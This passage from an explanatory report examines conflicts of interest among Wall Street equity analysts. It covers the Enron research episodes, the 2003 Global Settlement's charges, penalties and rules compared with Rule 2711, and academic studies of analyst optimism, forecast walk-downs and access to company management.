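A Merrill official testified that Olson's departure was "not in any way connected" to his research on Enron, but agreed that companies commonly considered research when they awarded banking business, Investment Executive's *U.S. senator says Merrill Lynch helped Enron cook books* reported. The memos are good evidence of why the bankers thought they had lost the deal. The claim that Merrill removed Olson for the same reason is a fairly strong inference from the order of events. The upgrade is weaker evidence,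 because almost every other analyst also recommended Enron, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why John Olson Wasn't Bullish on Enron*.

Olson was still wary of Enron after he moved to a small Houston firm. A CNN/Money columnist (2002) who interviewed him in April 2000 found that he thought Enron's share price was silly but would not say so on the record because he feared retribution from the company's investor-relations staff.

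Carol Coale, another analyst who questioned Enron, told CNN (2002) that a man at the company first tried to intimidate her and then changed his approach. He warned her that a downgrade would be a mistake because "positive events" would soon raise the share price, and said "we want you to look good as an analyst." This resembles the exchange in Lim's model, where management gives analysts information in return for optimism. The account is one analyst's recollection, given after Enron's collapse.

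### Fraud charges and lesser charges

The SEC accused only three of the ten original firms of fraud. Donaldson's testimony and the SEC's announcement of the court's approval divide the charges as follows:

| Charge | Firms |
|---|---|
| Publishing fraudulent research | CSFB, Merrill Lynch, Salomon |
| Publishing research that was exaggerated, unbalanced or without a reasonable basis | CSFB, Merrill Lynch, Salomon, Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Piper Jaffray, UBS Warburg |
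| Receiving payments for research without disclosing them | Piper Jaffray, UBS Warburg |
| Making undisclosed payments for research | Bear Stearns, J.P. Morgan, Morgan Stanley, Piper Jaffray, UBS Warburg |
| "Spinning", or giving executives sought-after new shares in the hope of winning their companies' banking business | CSFB, Salomon |
| Failing to manage analysts' conflicts and supervise staff | all ten |

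The SEC based its fraud charges on evidence that analysts did not believe what they published. Its lesser charges over research did not require such evidence. CSFB, for instance, kept a $79 target price on Winstar until early April 2001, when the share price had fallen to 31 cents. The SEC alleged that the target had no reasonable basis, which could be true whether the analyst was careless or dishonest.

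The fraud charges against the three firms concerned research on six companies: GoTo and InfoSpace at Merrill, Focal and Metromedia Fiber at Salomon, and Synopsys and Digital Impact at CSFB. Salomon alone covered more than a thousand companies, but the six cases don't show how many ratings were insincere. Investigators look for e-mails that contradict published ratings, so the messages they released may make dishonesty look more typical than it was. However, an analyst who inflated a rating and told nobody left no e-mails for them to find.

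No court tested the evidence, because the firms and both analysts settled without admitting or denying the charges. Blodget agreed to NASD's findings before any hearing. A bank might settle even a weak case against it to avoid a long trial and the publication of more e-mails. The quotations are hard to dispute, but the banks never had to explain them in court.

Even so, the e-mails can help show whether analysts believed what they published, which forecast data can't. They were written at the time, mostly to colleagues, by people who did not expect regulators to read them. In the cases they cover, they are strong evidence against innocent explanations for optimism, such as wishful thinking or an honest forecast of the most likely outcome.

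They also partly support the selection argument, that banks win business from companies their analysts already like. Salomon's bankers would not pitch for a deal unless the analyst was going to support it, and Merrill's internet analysts vetoed deals they could not back. Many favourable ratings of banking clients may therefore have been sincere at first. At Salomon and CSFB, most of the pressure in the e-mails came later, when an analyst wanted to downgrade a company or stop covering it. For example, a CSFB analyst who took over coverage of Digital Impact in 2001 tried twice to drop it, but gave way to a banker both times and left the rating at "buy".

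### The money

The ten firms agreed to pay $487.5 million in penalties and $387.5 million in disgorgement, which is the surrender of improper gains. This $875 million included the $100 million Merrill had already paid to the states. The firms also had to spend $432.5 million over five years on independent research for their customers, and seven of them had to pay $80 million for investor education. The total was just under $1.4 billion.

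Salomon's $150 million penalty was the largest in any civil securities case up to then. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003) required Merrill to pay $75 million for independent research and $25 million for education on top of the earlier $100 million, which was less than the revenue Blodget had credited to his team's deals in a single year.

Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman $15 million, and the regulators barred both from the industry for life. Salomon had paid Grubman at least $67.5 million between 1999 and his departure in August 2002, more than four times his $15 million payment. Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives* reported that the SEC later brought proceedings against two of his former managers for failing to supervise him.

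Half of the $775 million from the firms other than Merrill went into funds for customers who had bought the shares the regulators named, and the other half went to the states. The firms could not deduct the penalties from their taxes or claim them on insurance. Donaldson conceded that investors had lost far more than the settlement could repay.

### What Rule 2711 required and what the settlement added

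By the time of the settlement, analysts across the industry were already subject to Rule 2711 and similar stock-exchange rules. These had five main provisions, as Donaldson summarised them:

- A firm could not tie an analyst's pay to a specific banking deal.
- It could not offer favourable research in order to win business.
- Its bankers faced restrictions on reviewing research reports before publication.
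- Its analysts faced restrictions on trading in the shares they covered.
- It had to observe "quiet periods", during which it could not publish research on certain companies.

Analysts also had to disclose in their reports any financial interest that they or their firms had in the shares. Spitzer's office told IR Impact that these rules didn't go far enough. The settlement imposed stricter ones on the sanctioned banks:

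| | Rule 2711 as approved in May 2002 | Global Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No link to specific banking deals | No direct or indirect link to banking, and no input from bankers; a significant part must depend on the quality and accuracy of research |
| Organisation | Limits on bankers' review of reports | Separate premises, reporting lines, budgets, and legal and compliance staff |
| Choice of companies | No promises of favourable research | Bankers have no say in which companies analysts cover |
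| Pitches and road shows | Restrictions on pitches proposed in 2003 | Analysts may take part in neither |
| Dropping a company | Notice to investors proposed in 2003 | Final report that gives the reasons |

The settlement restricted analysts' pay more tightly than Rule 2711 did. Rule 2711 would have stopped CSFB from giving an analyst 3% of a deal, but as Donaldson described it, the rule would not obviously have stopped a bank from paying all its analysts from a pool that grew with total banking revenue. The settlement prohibited both practices and required banks to document their decisions on analysts' pay.

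Conversations between analysts and bankers were harder to regulate, because regulators wanted some of them to continue. An analyst who tells bankers that a company is not fit to sell shares to the public protects investors. The SEC's *Statement Regarding Global Settlement Related to Analyst Conflicts of Interest* (2003) calls this the role of a "gatekeeper", as opposed to a "cheerleader". The banks therefore had to set up and police a firewall between research and investment banking that let through only the communications analysts needed to act as gatekeepers.

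Each bank had to hire an independent monitor acceptable to the SEC. The monitor would review the bank's compliance once, on a schedule the bank knew well in advance. The review would begin eighteen months after the court's judgment, and the monitor would report to the regulators within the next six months. After five years, the bank itself had to certify that it had complied.

The banks also had to warn readers on the first page of every report that they did or sought business with the companies they covered. Every quarter, each bank had to publish its analysts' names with their ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts, so that outsiders could compare the analysts' records.

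The two sets of rules were already converging in 2003. NASD and the stock exchange had proposed to restrict analysts' part in pitches, further reduce bankers' influence on analysts' pay, and ban "booster shots", which are reports that an offering's managers publish within 15 days of the date insiders become free to sell their shares. The SEC's Regulation Analyst Certification took effect on 14 April 2003. It requires analysts to disclose whether anyone paid them for the views in a report and to certify that those views are their own, so an analyst who published a "buy" on a share they privately called a "pig" would now also be signing a false statement.

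All these rules applied to brokers, banks and their staff. None of them bound the chief executive who swore at CSFB's banker.

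## Comparing analysts with and without banking ties

The e-mails show what a few analysts thought of a few companies. To learn how common bias was, economists compared the research that affiliated and unaffiliated analysts published on the same company at about the same time. Both groups were assessing the same business with the same news, so the comparison measures the extra optimism that goes with a banking tie, but not any optimism both groups share.

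### Ratings differ more than forecasts

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, started with 2,400 share sales made from 1989 to 1994 by companies already listed in the United States. For each sale, they took the last forecast or rating that the lead underwriter's analyst published beforehand and paired it with the one closest in date from an analyst whose bank had not underwritten the company's shares in 1985–94. Paired earnings forecasts or ratings had to be published within 60 days of each other, and paired forecasts of long-term growth, which were rarer, within a year.

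| | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of this year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Forecast of next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast of long-term earnings growth, per year | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Ratings of "strong buy" or "buy" | 79.8% | 61.3% |
| Ratings of "hold" | 19.5% | 33.0% |
| Ratings of "sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

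The two groups expected almost the same earnings, yet the underwriters' analysts rated the shares much more highly. Lin and McNichols point out that anyone can check an earnings forecast within a year. A growth forecast takes five years to check, and a rating often has no stated horizon, so an analyst who wanted to please a client would run the least risk by inflating the rating. But the difference in ratings could also be honest, because analysts who agree about next year's earnings can disagree about later years.

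Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) found a much larger gap in growth forecasts around share issues, about 4 percentage points compared with 0.6, but they did not match the forecasts by company. Lin and McNichols suspect that affiliated analysts cover more small companies, whose earnings any analyst would expect to grow faster. If so, most of the 4-point gap reflects differences between companies rather than banking ties.

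### Returns on newly listed shares

An underwriter's analyst has the most reason to be optimistic just after a company's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, because the bank has sold the shares to its clients and hopes to run the company's next offering. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, examined 391 US IPOs from 1990 and 1991. Within a year, analysts at the lead underwriters had issued 112 "buy" recommendations on these companies, and analysts at other firms had issued 102.

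| Average return, relative to shares of companies of similar size | "Buy" from the lead underwriter | "Buy" from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Following 12 months | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as if to support the price. Investors reacted less to their recommendations than to those of other analysts, although the difference in three-day returns could be due to chance. Over the next year, the shares that underwriters' analysts rated "buy" did about 18 percentage points worse than those other analysts rated "buy", which suggests that investors had not been skeptical enough of the underwriters' analysts.

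Michaely and Womack compared each large broker's recommendations on its own clients with its recommendations on other companies. The clients' shares did worse at 12 of 14 brokers, so differences in skill between brokers can't explain the result. The choice of companies is a more serious problem for the comparison. Banks are expected to cover the companies they bring to market, while other analysts can pick the ones they like, and only 41 companies received a "buy" from both groups. Much of the 18-point gap could therefore come from unaffiliated analysts choosing better companies, even if the underwriters' analysts were sincere.

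Lin and McNichols compared ratings from analysts with and without banking ties on the same group of companies and found no significant difference in later returns. They followed each recommendation for up to 250 trading days, stopping when the analyst changed it or dropped the company. Their estimates are imprecise. In the first year after an offering, "strong buy" ratings from lead underwriters returned half a percentage point less than those from unaffiliated analysts, but the data are also consistent with a shortfall of about 4 points. The estimates do rule out a gap as large as the one Michaely and Womack found, at least for established companies.

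### An honest enthusiast may win the mandate

The gap in ratings could also come from selection, since companies may hire banks whose analysts already like their shares. Suppose three analysts expect a company's earnings to grow by 10%, 15% and 20% a year, and the company hires the third analyst's bank. The affiliated forecast is then 20% and the average unaffiliated forecast is 12.5%, even though all three analysts reported what they believed.

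Analysts add to this effect when they veto deals. Lin and McNichols quote an analyst who claimed in 1997 to have turned down two deals for every one that Salomon had done in the previous year.

Later returns do not show whether an optimistic analyst was sincere. If earnings in the example grow by 15%, the enthusiast was too optimistic by 5 points, and investors who believed him lost money just as they would have if he had lied. The timing of the optimism does not show it either. In Lin and McNichols's data, the gap between the two groups' average ratings was about 0.2 of a step on a five-step scale three years before an offering, rose to 0.5 in the last year before it, and fell to 0.1 two years afterwards. Analysts trying to win a deal would produce this pattern, but so would a company that chose its underwriter when one analyst happened to be unusually keen.

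Comparing an analyst's clients with the other companies the analyst covers does not remove the problem either. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about the shares their banks had underwritten than about other shares. This rules out general optimism as the explanation, but the analysts may still have sincerely preferred the companies that became clients.

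Lin and McNichols looked for an answer in share prices. Over three days, an unaffiliated "hold" lowered the price by about 0.7%, while a "hold" from the lead underwriter lowered it by 2.2 percentage points more. Investors reacted similarly to "buy" and "strong buy" ratings from both groups. If companies had just chosen the most optimistic analysts, they argue, investors should have discounted those analysts' "buy" ratings as well. They conclude that affiliated analysts wrote "hold" when they meant "sell".

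That is a reasonable inference, but investors may also have thought that the underwriter's analyst knew the company better, which would have offset any doubts they had about the analyst's "buy" ratings. There is some sign of this in the second year after an offering, when a "strong buy" from the lead underwriter raised the price by 1.4 points more than one from an unaffiliated analyst. Price reactions also reflect only what investors believed about analysts, who may have sincerely believed their own ratings.

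### One analyst's ratings and forecasts

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, found a more direct test. An analyst who sincerely favors a stock should be optimistic in both her rating and her earnings forecast, but one who inflates ratings for a client does not have the same reason to inflate forecasts, because different people act on ratings and forecasts.

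To show this, they used the size of trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, treating trades of up to $20,000 as those of small investors and trades above $50,000 as those of institutions. As in their earlier study of trading, only large investors discounted favourable ratings. Small investors tended to buy after a new earnings forecast whether it was higher or lower than the analyst's last one, while large investors bought after increases and sold after cuts. An inflated rating therefore attracted small investors with little harm to the analyst's standing with institutions, whereas an inflated forecast risked annoying institutions without attracting more small buyers. Analysts also had reason not to inflate forecasts just before results, because managers then preferred forecasts they could beat.

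In their main test, Malmendier and Shanthikumar used ratings and forecasts that the same analyst issued on the same share on the same day, in the 80 days before annual results. The data ran to 2008. They included only analysts who were affiliated with some of the companies they covered but not others, and only companies that had recently sold shares. They measured optimism as the distance between an analyst's rating or forecast and the average of other analysts' ratings or forecasts.

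When unaffiliated analysts gave more optimistic ratings, their forecasts were also slightly more optimistic, though not significantly so. For affiliated analysts, by contrast, a one-standard-deviation rise in the optimism of their ratings was associated with forecasts that were 59% more pessimistic. Sincere enthusiasm does not explain this well. The statistical evidence for the difference is only moderately strong, with a p-value between 0.02 and 0.05 in a one-sided test.

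An analyst who expected a poor year followed by rapid growth could sincerely combine a high rating with a low earnings forecast. But affiliated analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were, if anything, lower than unaffiliated analysts', although Lin and McNichols had found them slightly higher in 1989–94. An analyst might also consider a share cheap despite its modest earnings. That is harder to rule out, but it is not obvious why affiliated analysts would think so more often.

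The timing of rating changes supports the case for deliberate bias. Affiliated analysts kept a "strong buy" 40 days longer than unaffiliated analysts, but dropped a "strong sell" 24 days sooner. They revised their earnings forecasts at nearly the same speed as the others, so they weren't simply slow to notice bad news. This fits the e-mails from Salomon and CSFB, in which bankers objected when an analyst wanted to downgrade a client.

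Malmendier and Shanthikumar also tried to identify individual analysts who distort their ratings, by subtracting the optimism of each forecast from the optimism of the accompanying rating. They found a positive difference in 56% of cases and concluded that strategic distortion was widespread, which is too strong because about half the differences would be positive if ratings and forecasts varied at random. The persistence of the pattern is better evidence. An analyst with a positive difference on a share had a 62% chance of another one the next time, compared with 49% for an analyst without one. The figures were almost the same for affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, so if the measure captures distortion, banking ties are not the only cause.

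### Employers that depend more on banking

Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, avoided the selection problem by measuring how much of each employer's revenue came from investment banking and how much from trading commissions, regardless of which bank had worked for which company. One analyst's opinion of one stock has hardly any effect on those proportions. The method also covers banks that only hope to win a company's business, whose analysts would count as unaffiliated in a comparison of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

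One study collected revenue figures from the regulatory filings of 232 firms that employed analysts and matched them to more than 110,000 recommendations from 1994 to 2003. About 26% of the ratings in force at the end of a quarter were above the median rating for the stock. When banking's share of a firm's revenue was one standard deviation higher (about 12 percentage points), the probability of such a rating was 1.5 percentage points higher, or about 6% of its usual level. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share from trading commissions (about 25 percentage points) was associated with a rise of only 0.3 percentage points, or 1% of the usual level. The effect of banking was larger during the stock boom of the late 1990s.

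A rise of 1.5 points is much smaller than the 18-point gap in "buy" ratings that Lin and McNichols found, but the samples differed. Lin and McNichols studied underwriters in the months before a deal, when the fees were near, while Agrawal and Chen averaged over all the companies an analyst covered, including many that were unlikely to hire a bank soon. In companion work, Agrawal and Chen found, as Lin and McNichols had, that conflicts affected forecasts of long-term growth but not short-term earnings forecasts.

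### Whether investors discounted the bias

If investors understand that an analyst is pressured to be positive, her upgrades should move prices less and her downgrades more. Agrawal and Chen found both effects. Stocks that gained a "strong buy" rose by an average of 2.4% over three days, and the rise was about 0.3 percentage points smaller when the employer's banking share was one standard deviation higher. Stocks that lost a "strong buy" fell by 4.3%, and the same difference in banking share made the fall about 0.4 percentage points larger. Investors also traded less on the conflicted analysts' upgrades and more on their downgrades.

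Over the following year, the returns on these shares were not systematically related to the size of the analyst's conflict of interest. Prices had apparently adjusted by about the right amount at the start, even during the boom. Agrawal and Chen conclude that conflicted analysts did not systematically mislead investors.

Their conclusion is about the investors who set prices, who can be institutions, so it is compatible with the finding that small investors took ratings literally. It also implies that small investors probably suffered less harm, because believing an analyst does not make someone overpay if sceptical institutions have already corrected the price. Such an investor may still trade too often or hold too few companies.

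Other evidence suggests that prices did not always adjust. Newly listed shares in Michaely and Womack's sample did poorly after the underwriter rated them "buy", though the choice of companies may explain part of this. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan found that share prices reflected analysts' growth forecasts without correcting for their optimism. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that shares did worse after upgrades by investment banks than after upgrades by brokers without banking business and by independent research firms. The market seems to have corrected best for ratings on established companies, which had long records and were covered by many other analysts.

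Spindler (2006), in *Conflict or Credibility*, goes further than Agrawal and Chen and argues that conflicted research benefited the markets. Securities law made it costly for a company to communicate good news directly when it sold shares. In his theory, a favourable report from the underwriter's analyst conveyed that inside information credibly, and promising such a report also committed the bank to work harder for the company. The stronger reaction to underwriters' "strong buy" ratings in Lin and McNichols's second year gives this some support. In 1990 and 1991, though, newly listed shares did badly after an underwriter's "buy". If Spindler's effect were the main one, they should have done well, since outsiders know least about such companies.

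### Whether optimism won business

Bankers pressured analysts because they believed that companies rewarded favourable research. In surveys cited by Michaely and Womack, around three-quarters of executives named the quality of a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst as key factors in choosing a lead underwriter. But a company that wants a respected analyst may not want the one who writes the most favourable research.

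Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2006) tested whether optimistic recommendations raised a bank's chance of winning a mandate, and found no general effect. According to Agrawal and Chen, the study did find that optimism helped a bank become a co-manager (a junior underwriter) on deals led by a commercial bank. A rating had little chance of changing the outcome because companies tended to keep the same lead underwriter. In Lin and McNichols's data on 7,295 offerings, the previous lead underwriter led 65% of a company's later offerings, while a previous co-manager moved up to lead only 8%.

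This result weakens the selection argument as well as the bankers' case. If companies chose banks for their analysts' sincere optimism, the analysts' ratings should have predicted which banks won the mandates, and in general they didn't.

Analysts could still have had good reason to publish optimistic ratings. If every bank bidding for a deal rates the company "buy", the rating can't explain which bank wins. But a bank that gives a lower rating may lose the deal because of it, as Merrill's experience with Enron suggests. Such cases would be hard to detect statistically, because few analysts at banks were willing to publish a negative rating.

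Employers also rewarded optimism directly. Hong and Kubik (2003) found that optimistic analysts had better careers than equally accurate colleagues, and that this pattern was stronger among analysts who covered companies their own firm had underwritten. An analyst would therefore have a career reason to be optimistic whether or not her report won the bank a deal.

### Brokers without an investment bank

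Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006) found that full-service firms, which have both banking and brokerage businesses, issued less optimistic forecasts and recommendations than brokers with no banking business. If banking were the main source of optimism, the brokers without it should have been the most cautious. The researchers concluded that the wish to generate trades drove optimism more than underwriting did.

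This is hard to reconcile with the very small effect of commissions that Agrawal and Chen measured. The discrepancy may arise partly because Cowen and colleagues compared types of firm, which differ in more than their sources of income. Full-service firms tend to be large and to have reputations to protect, and Agrawal and Chen found that large firms gave lower ratings than small ones after allowing for their revenue mix. Full-service firms may therefore be cautious partly because they are large. Even so, the comparison is strong evidence that analysts can be optimistic without any banking business to win.

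Optimistic research also seems to have brought in trades more reliably than it won investment banking mandates. Agrawal and Chen cite Irvine (2004) and Jackson (2005), who both found that it increased a broker's share of trading. Commissions also provided more of the revenue at the analysts' employers, an average of 29% compared with 14% from investment banking.

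## Forecast histories: did pleasing management pay?

Analysts at brokers with no investment bank may have been optimistic to win trading commissions or to keep their access to management. Economists tested the second explanation by using databases of old forecasts to check whether analysts who pleased a company's managers later forecast its earnings more accurately than their rivals did.

### Optimism where earnings are hard to predict

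Francis and Philbrick (1993) proposed that analysts deliberately forecast higher earnings than they expect to stay on good terms with management, for instance to make up for an unfavourable recommendation. On this theory, as in Lim's model, analysts should be most optimistic about companies whose earnings are hard to predict, because access to management is most valuable there. Das, Levine and Sivaramakrishnan (1998) found that pattern in annual forecasts from Value Line, which sells its research by subscription and has no banking clients to please.

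Eames and Glover challenged this finding in *Earnings predictability and the direction of analysts' earnings forecast errors* (2003). Forecasts usually turn out too high when a company has a bad year, and very low earnings are among the hardest to predict. Forecasts for unpredictable companies could therefore look more optimistic because more of those companies had bad years. When they controlled for the level of earnings, Eames and Glover found no significant link between optimism and unpredictability.

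Controlling for actual earnings is open to objection, because analysts don't know them when they forecast and because doing so also removes part of the forecast error under study. In their 2017 paper on forecasts made shortly before quarterly results, Eames and Glover therefore controlled for forecast earnings instead, and found that less predictable earnings went with more pessimistic forecasts. They suggest that analysts with little other information follow the company's hints, and that late in the quarter companies hint at lower earnings. If so, analysts depended on management, but this did not make them optimistic.

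### The walk-down

Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2001), in *The Walkdown to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, tracked about 680,000 forecasts of annual earnings from 1983 to 1998. They sorted the forecasts by the number of months left before the company announced its results. In the 1990s, analysts typically started too high and "walked down" their forecasts until, in the last month, the forecasts were slightly too low and the company could beat them.

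The table converts the median errors into cents on a $30 share. Positive figures mean the forecast was too high.

| Years | 12 months before results | 6 months | 3 months | Last month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983–85 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1986–88 | 16.5 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 1989–91 | 17.4 | 8.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 1992–94 | 10.8 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| 1995–98 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.5 |

Forecasts fell towards actual earnings in every period, but the typical forecast ended up below them only after 1992. The change also appeared among companies that existed from 1986 to 1998, so new companies in the database did not cause it. A forecast that is 1.5 cents too low is only slightly wrong, but the error is enough to make a company "beat" the forecast rather than "miss" it. In the last month before results in 1995–98, the share of companies whose median forecast was too low was 22 percentage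 points higher than the share whose median forecast was too high.

The same forecasts can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether a researcher uses the mean or the median. Over the whole period, the median forecast in the last month was 0.9 cents too low, while the mean was 2.4 cents too high. Abarbanell and Lehavy warn in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings* that small asymmetries in the distribution of forecast errors can exaggerate or hide apparent bias.

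### Why executives want forecasts they can beat

Suppose a company will earn $2.00 a share this year, and an analyst revises her forecast after each quarter's results.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for the year | Error |
|---|---|---|
| February, after last year's results | $2.20 | 20 cents too high |
| May, after the first quarter | $2.12 | 12 cents too high |
| August, after the second quarter | $2.05 | 5 cents too high |
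| November, after the third quarter | $1.98 | 2 cents too low |

In February the company announces earnings of $2.00 a share, 2 cents above the forecast. The share price rises, and the analyst publishes a generous forecast for the following year, which also supports the price. Executives can then sell their shares.

This timing suits executives because many companies let them trade only in the weeks after results. Richardson and colleagues cite a study that found 80% of firms had formal blackout periods by 1997. They also cite evidence that investors punish a miss more than they reward a beat of the same size, and compare results with the latest forecast, however analysts arrived at it. The cuts from $2.20 to $1.98 therefore don't cancel the benefit of beating the last forecast by 2 cents. An analyst who forecast $2.00 all year would be more accurate but less useful to an executive selling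 shares, because her first forecast would support the share price less and the company would only match her last.

Richardson and colleagues link the change after 1992 to executive pay and a new legal rule. The proportion of chief executives receiving stock options rose from 30% in 1980 to 70% in 1994, and in May 1991 the SEC in effect ended a rule that made executives hold shares for six months after exercising options. The timing fits this explanation, but many other things changed in the same years.

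Comparing companies gives better evidence. From 1994 to 1998, the researchers found 1,434 cases in which a company's insiders were net sellers in the 20 trading days after annual results, and 867 in which they were net buyers. Companies whose insiders sold met or beat the final forecast 77% of the time, compared with 61% for those whose insiders bought. Where the first forecast was too high, the figures were 65% and 50%.

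Executives might also have sold because an unexpectedly good result had raised the price. Richardson and colleagues looked for the switch from high to low forecasts partly to address this problem. But the switch doesn't rule this explanation out, because a company that recovers late in the year can surprise its own managers, who then sell at the higher price.

Analysts' forecasts could also be too low because they misread companies' public guidance. Eames and Glover cite evidence that when managers publish an earnings range, they privately expect a figure near the top, while analysts concentrate on the middle. But some analysts seem to keep their forecasts low knowingly. In 2019 an American Accounting Association release described analysts who reported good news to clients, for instance by raising a price target, without raising their earnings forecasts. When analysts raised a target, the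 company was up to 4.2% more likely to beat the same analyst's forecast for the current quarter.

Managers therefore reward analysts who start with high forecasts and lower them before the results are due, rather than analysts who are always optimistic. If an analyst stays optimistic to the end, the company's results are likely to fall short of the forecast.

### Four forecast patterns and their rewards

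Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, tested whether analysts who followed this pattern benefited from it. They used forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000, just before Regulation FD. Their annual data include 7,871 analysts and about 229,000 cases, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They classified each case by whether the analyst's first and last forecasts were above or below actual earnings, counting an exact forecast as below.

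They measured accuracy by ranking each analyst's last forecast against those of the other analysts who covered the same company that year, from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). This accounts for differences in difficulty between companies, because an unexpected loss makes forecasting harder for everyone who covers the company.

| First forecast, then last forecast | Share of cases | Accuracy score compared with "low, then high" |
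|---|---|---|
| High, then low | 26% | 5.1 points better |
| High, then high | 34% | 3.1 points worse |
| Low, then low | 31% | 0.1 points worse (not significant) |
| Low, then high | 9% | baseline |

Only the pattern that managers prefer, forecasts that move from high to low, was associated with better accuracy. Analysts who followed it scored 6.5 points better than all other analysts taken together. In the average case, 21 analysts covered the company, so each place in the ranking was worth 5 points and the advantage was a little more than one place. For quarterly forecasts, the advantage was about 11 points.

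Ke and Yu then looked at careers. They counted an analyst as fired if she disappeared from the database or moved from a broker with at least 25 analysts to a smaller one. By this measure, about 15% of analysts lost their jobs each year. An analyst who showed the high-then-low pattern at 25 percentage points more of her companies (one standard deviation) was about 1 percentage point less likely to be fired, after allowing for her accuracy that year. The reduction was about 1.5 points for analysts whose companies had heavy insider selling and hard-to-predict earnings. Accuracy mattered more, with a one-standard-deviation improvement lowering the risk by 3.9 points.

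Ke and Yu acknowledge that the measure of firing is rough, because some analysts who disappeared had probably left for better jobs. But they point out that less accurate analysts were more likely to disappear, which suggests that many departures were involuntary.

After allowing for the four patterns, however, Ke and Yu found that analysts whose forecasts were higher than their colleagues' were less accurate and more likely to lose their jobs. This is hard to reconcile with Hong and Kubik's finding that optimists had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. The difference may arise partly because Ke and Yu had already separated out the optimists who turned pessimistic before earnings were announced.

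Analysts who followed the high-then-low pattern also benefited at brokers that had earned nothing from investment banking between 1980 and 2002. Ke and Yu compared these brokers with banks that had led share offerings in at least 11 of those 23 years, and found no sign that either benefit was larger at the banks. Banking pressure may still have influenced the banks' analysts, but it can't explain the benefits at brokers with no banking income.

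### Favoured analysts or better ones

The link with same-year accuracy is partly suspect, because Ke and Yu used an analyst's last forecast both to classify her and to measure her accuracy. Suppose a company's prospects worsen during the year. An analyst who responds fully to the news will lower her forecast from too high to about right, while a slower colleague's forecast will stay too high. The first analyst will look both compliant and accurate, even if management gave her no help.

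Two results count against this explanation. Analysts who moved from low to high also revised their forecasts a good deal, but were no more accurate than those who stayed low. The advantage of the high-then-low pattern persisted when Ke and Yu controlled for the accuracy of each analyst's first forecast, so it did not arise simply because better forecasters followed that pattern.

A test on the following year's forecasts avoids the overlap. An analyst who showed the pattern at all her companies scored about 1 point better the next year than one who showed it at none, after allowing for accuracy in the first year. That is a fifth of a place in a ranking of 21 analysts. For quarterly forecasts, the difference could be due to chance. So even if pleasing management brought lasting access, it improved later accuracy only slightly.

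The advantage was only slightly larger where management had more to gain or private information was more valuable, although it should have been much larger there. For annual forecasts, it rose from 6.1 points to 7.6 at companies with both heavy insider selling and wide disagreement among analysts. These extra gains were no longer statistically significant when Ke and Yu used continuous measures of selling and disagreement instead of separating out the top quarter.

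Analysts who often followed the pattern were more experienced, worked for larger brokers and were more likely to be on *Institutional Investor*'s All-American team (13% compared with 10%). Ke and Yu argue that managers prefer to deal with influential analysts, but these differences could also mean that the analysts were simply better at their work.

### Accuracy after upgrades and downgrades

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, measured how favourable an analyst was by her recommendations rather than her forecasts. They compared each analyst's relative forecast accuracy before and after she issued a recommendation. If managers tell more to analysts who upgrade the company, those analysts' forecasts should improve more than those of analysts who downgrade it.

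The sample contained about 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), a University of Washington press release about the work. Analysts who issued more favourable recommendations improved more in relative accuracy. In the release, Matsumoto says those who downgraded also improved, but with a "significantly smaller increase".

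Chen and Matsumoto also checked how often analysts issued forecasts at the same time as others rather than on their own. An analyst with private information can revise at any time, while one who relies on public announcements will tend to revise when everyone else does. The results supported those of the first test.

Chen and Matsumoto's design avoids two problems in Ke and Yu's. They used different numbers to measure favour and accuracy, and they compared each analyst with her own earlier record, so a permanent difference in skill can't explain the result. Their comparison may understate the penalty, because an analyst who lost access and stopped covering the company would leave no later forecasts to measure.

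The difference between favourable and unfavourable analysts appeared before Regulation FD but not after it. One would expect this if the advantage came from private disclosure, because a disclosure rule would not make analysts less skilful or hard-working. But the sample covers less than two years after the rule, which may be too short to detect a real difference. The release says only that the regulation "may be marginally effective".

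### Inferring access from accuracy

Both studies inferred from better forecasts that an analyst had learned more from management. The researchers did not know which analysts got their calls returned or what executives told them. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) count Chen and Matsumoto's work among studies that use indirect measures of management access.

The information may have come before the upgrade. A finance director might tell a trusted analyst that the quarter is going well, and the analyst would then upgrade the share and forecast its earnings accurately. Chen and Matsumoto would find that accuracy improved after a favourable recommendation, and the pattern would disappear once a rule stopped such conversations. The company would have disclosed information selectively, but not as a reward for the upgrade.

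Analysts' effort could also change with their recommendations. An analyst who has told clients to avoid a share may have less reason to follow the company closely, so her forecasts would improve less than those of a colleague who still recommends it. Effort explains the change after Regulation FD less well, because clients' interest in a downgraded share would not obviously have changed when the rule took effect in October 2000.

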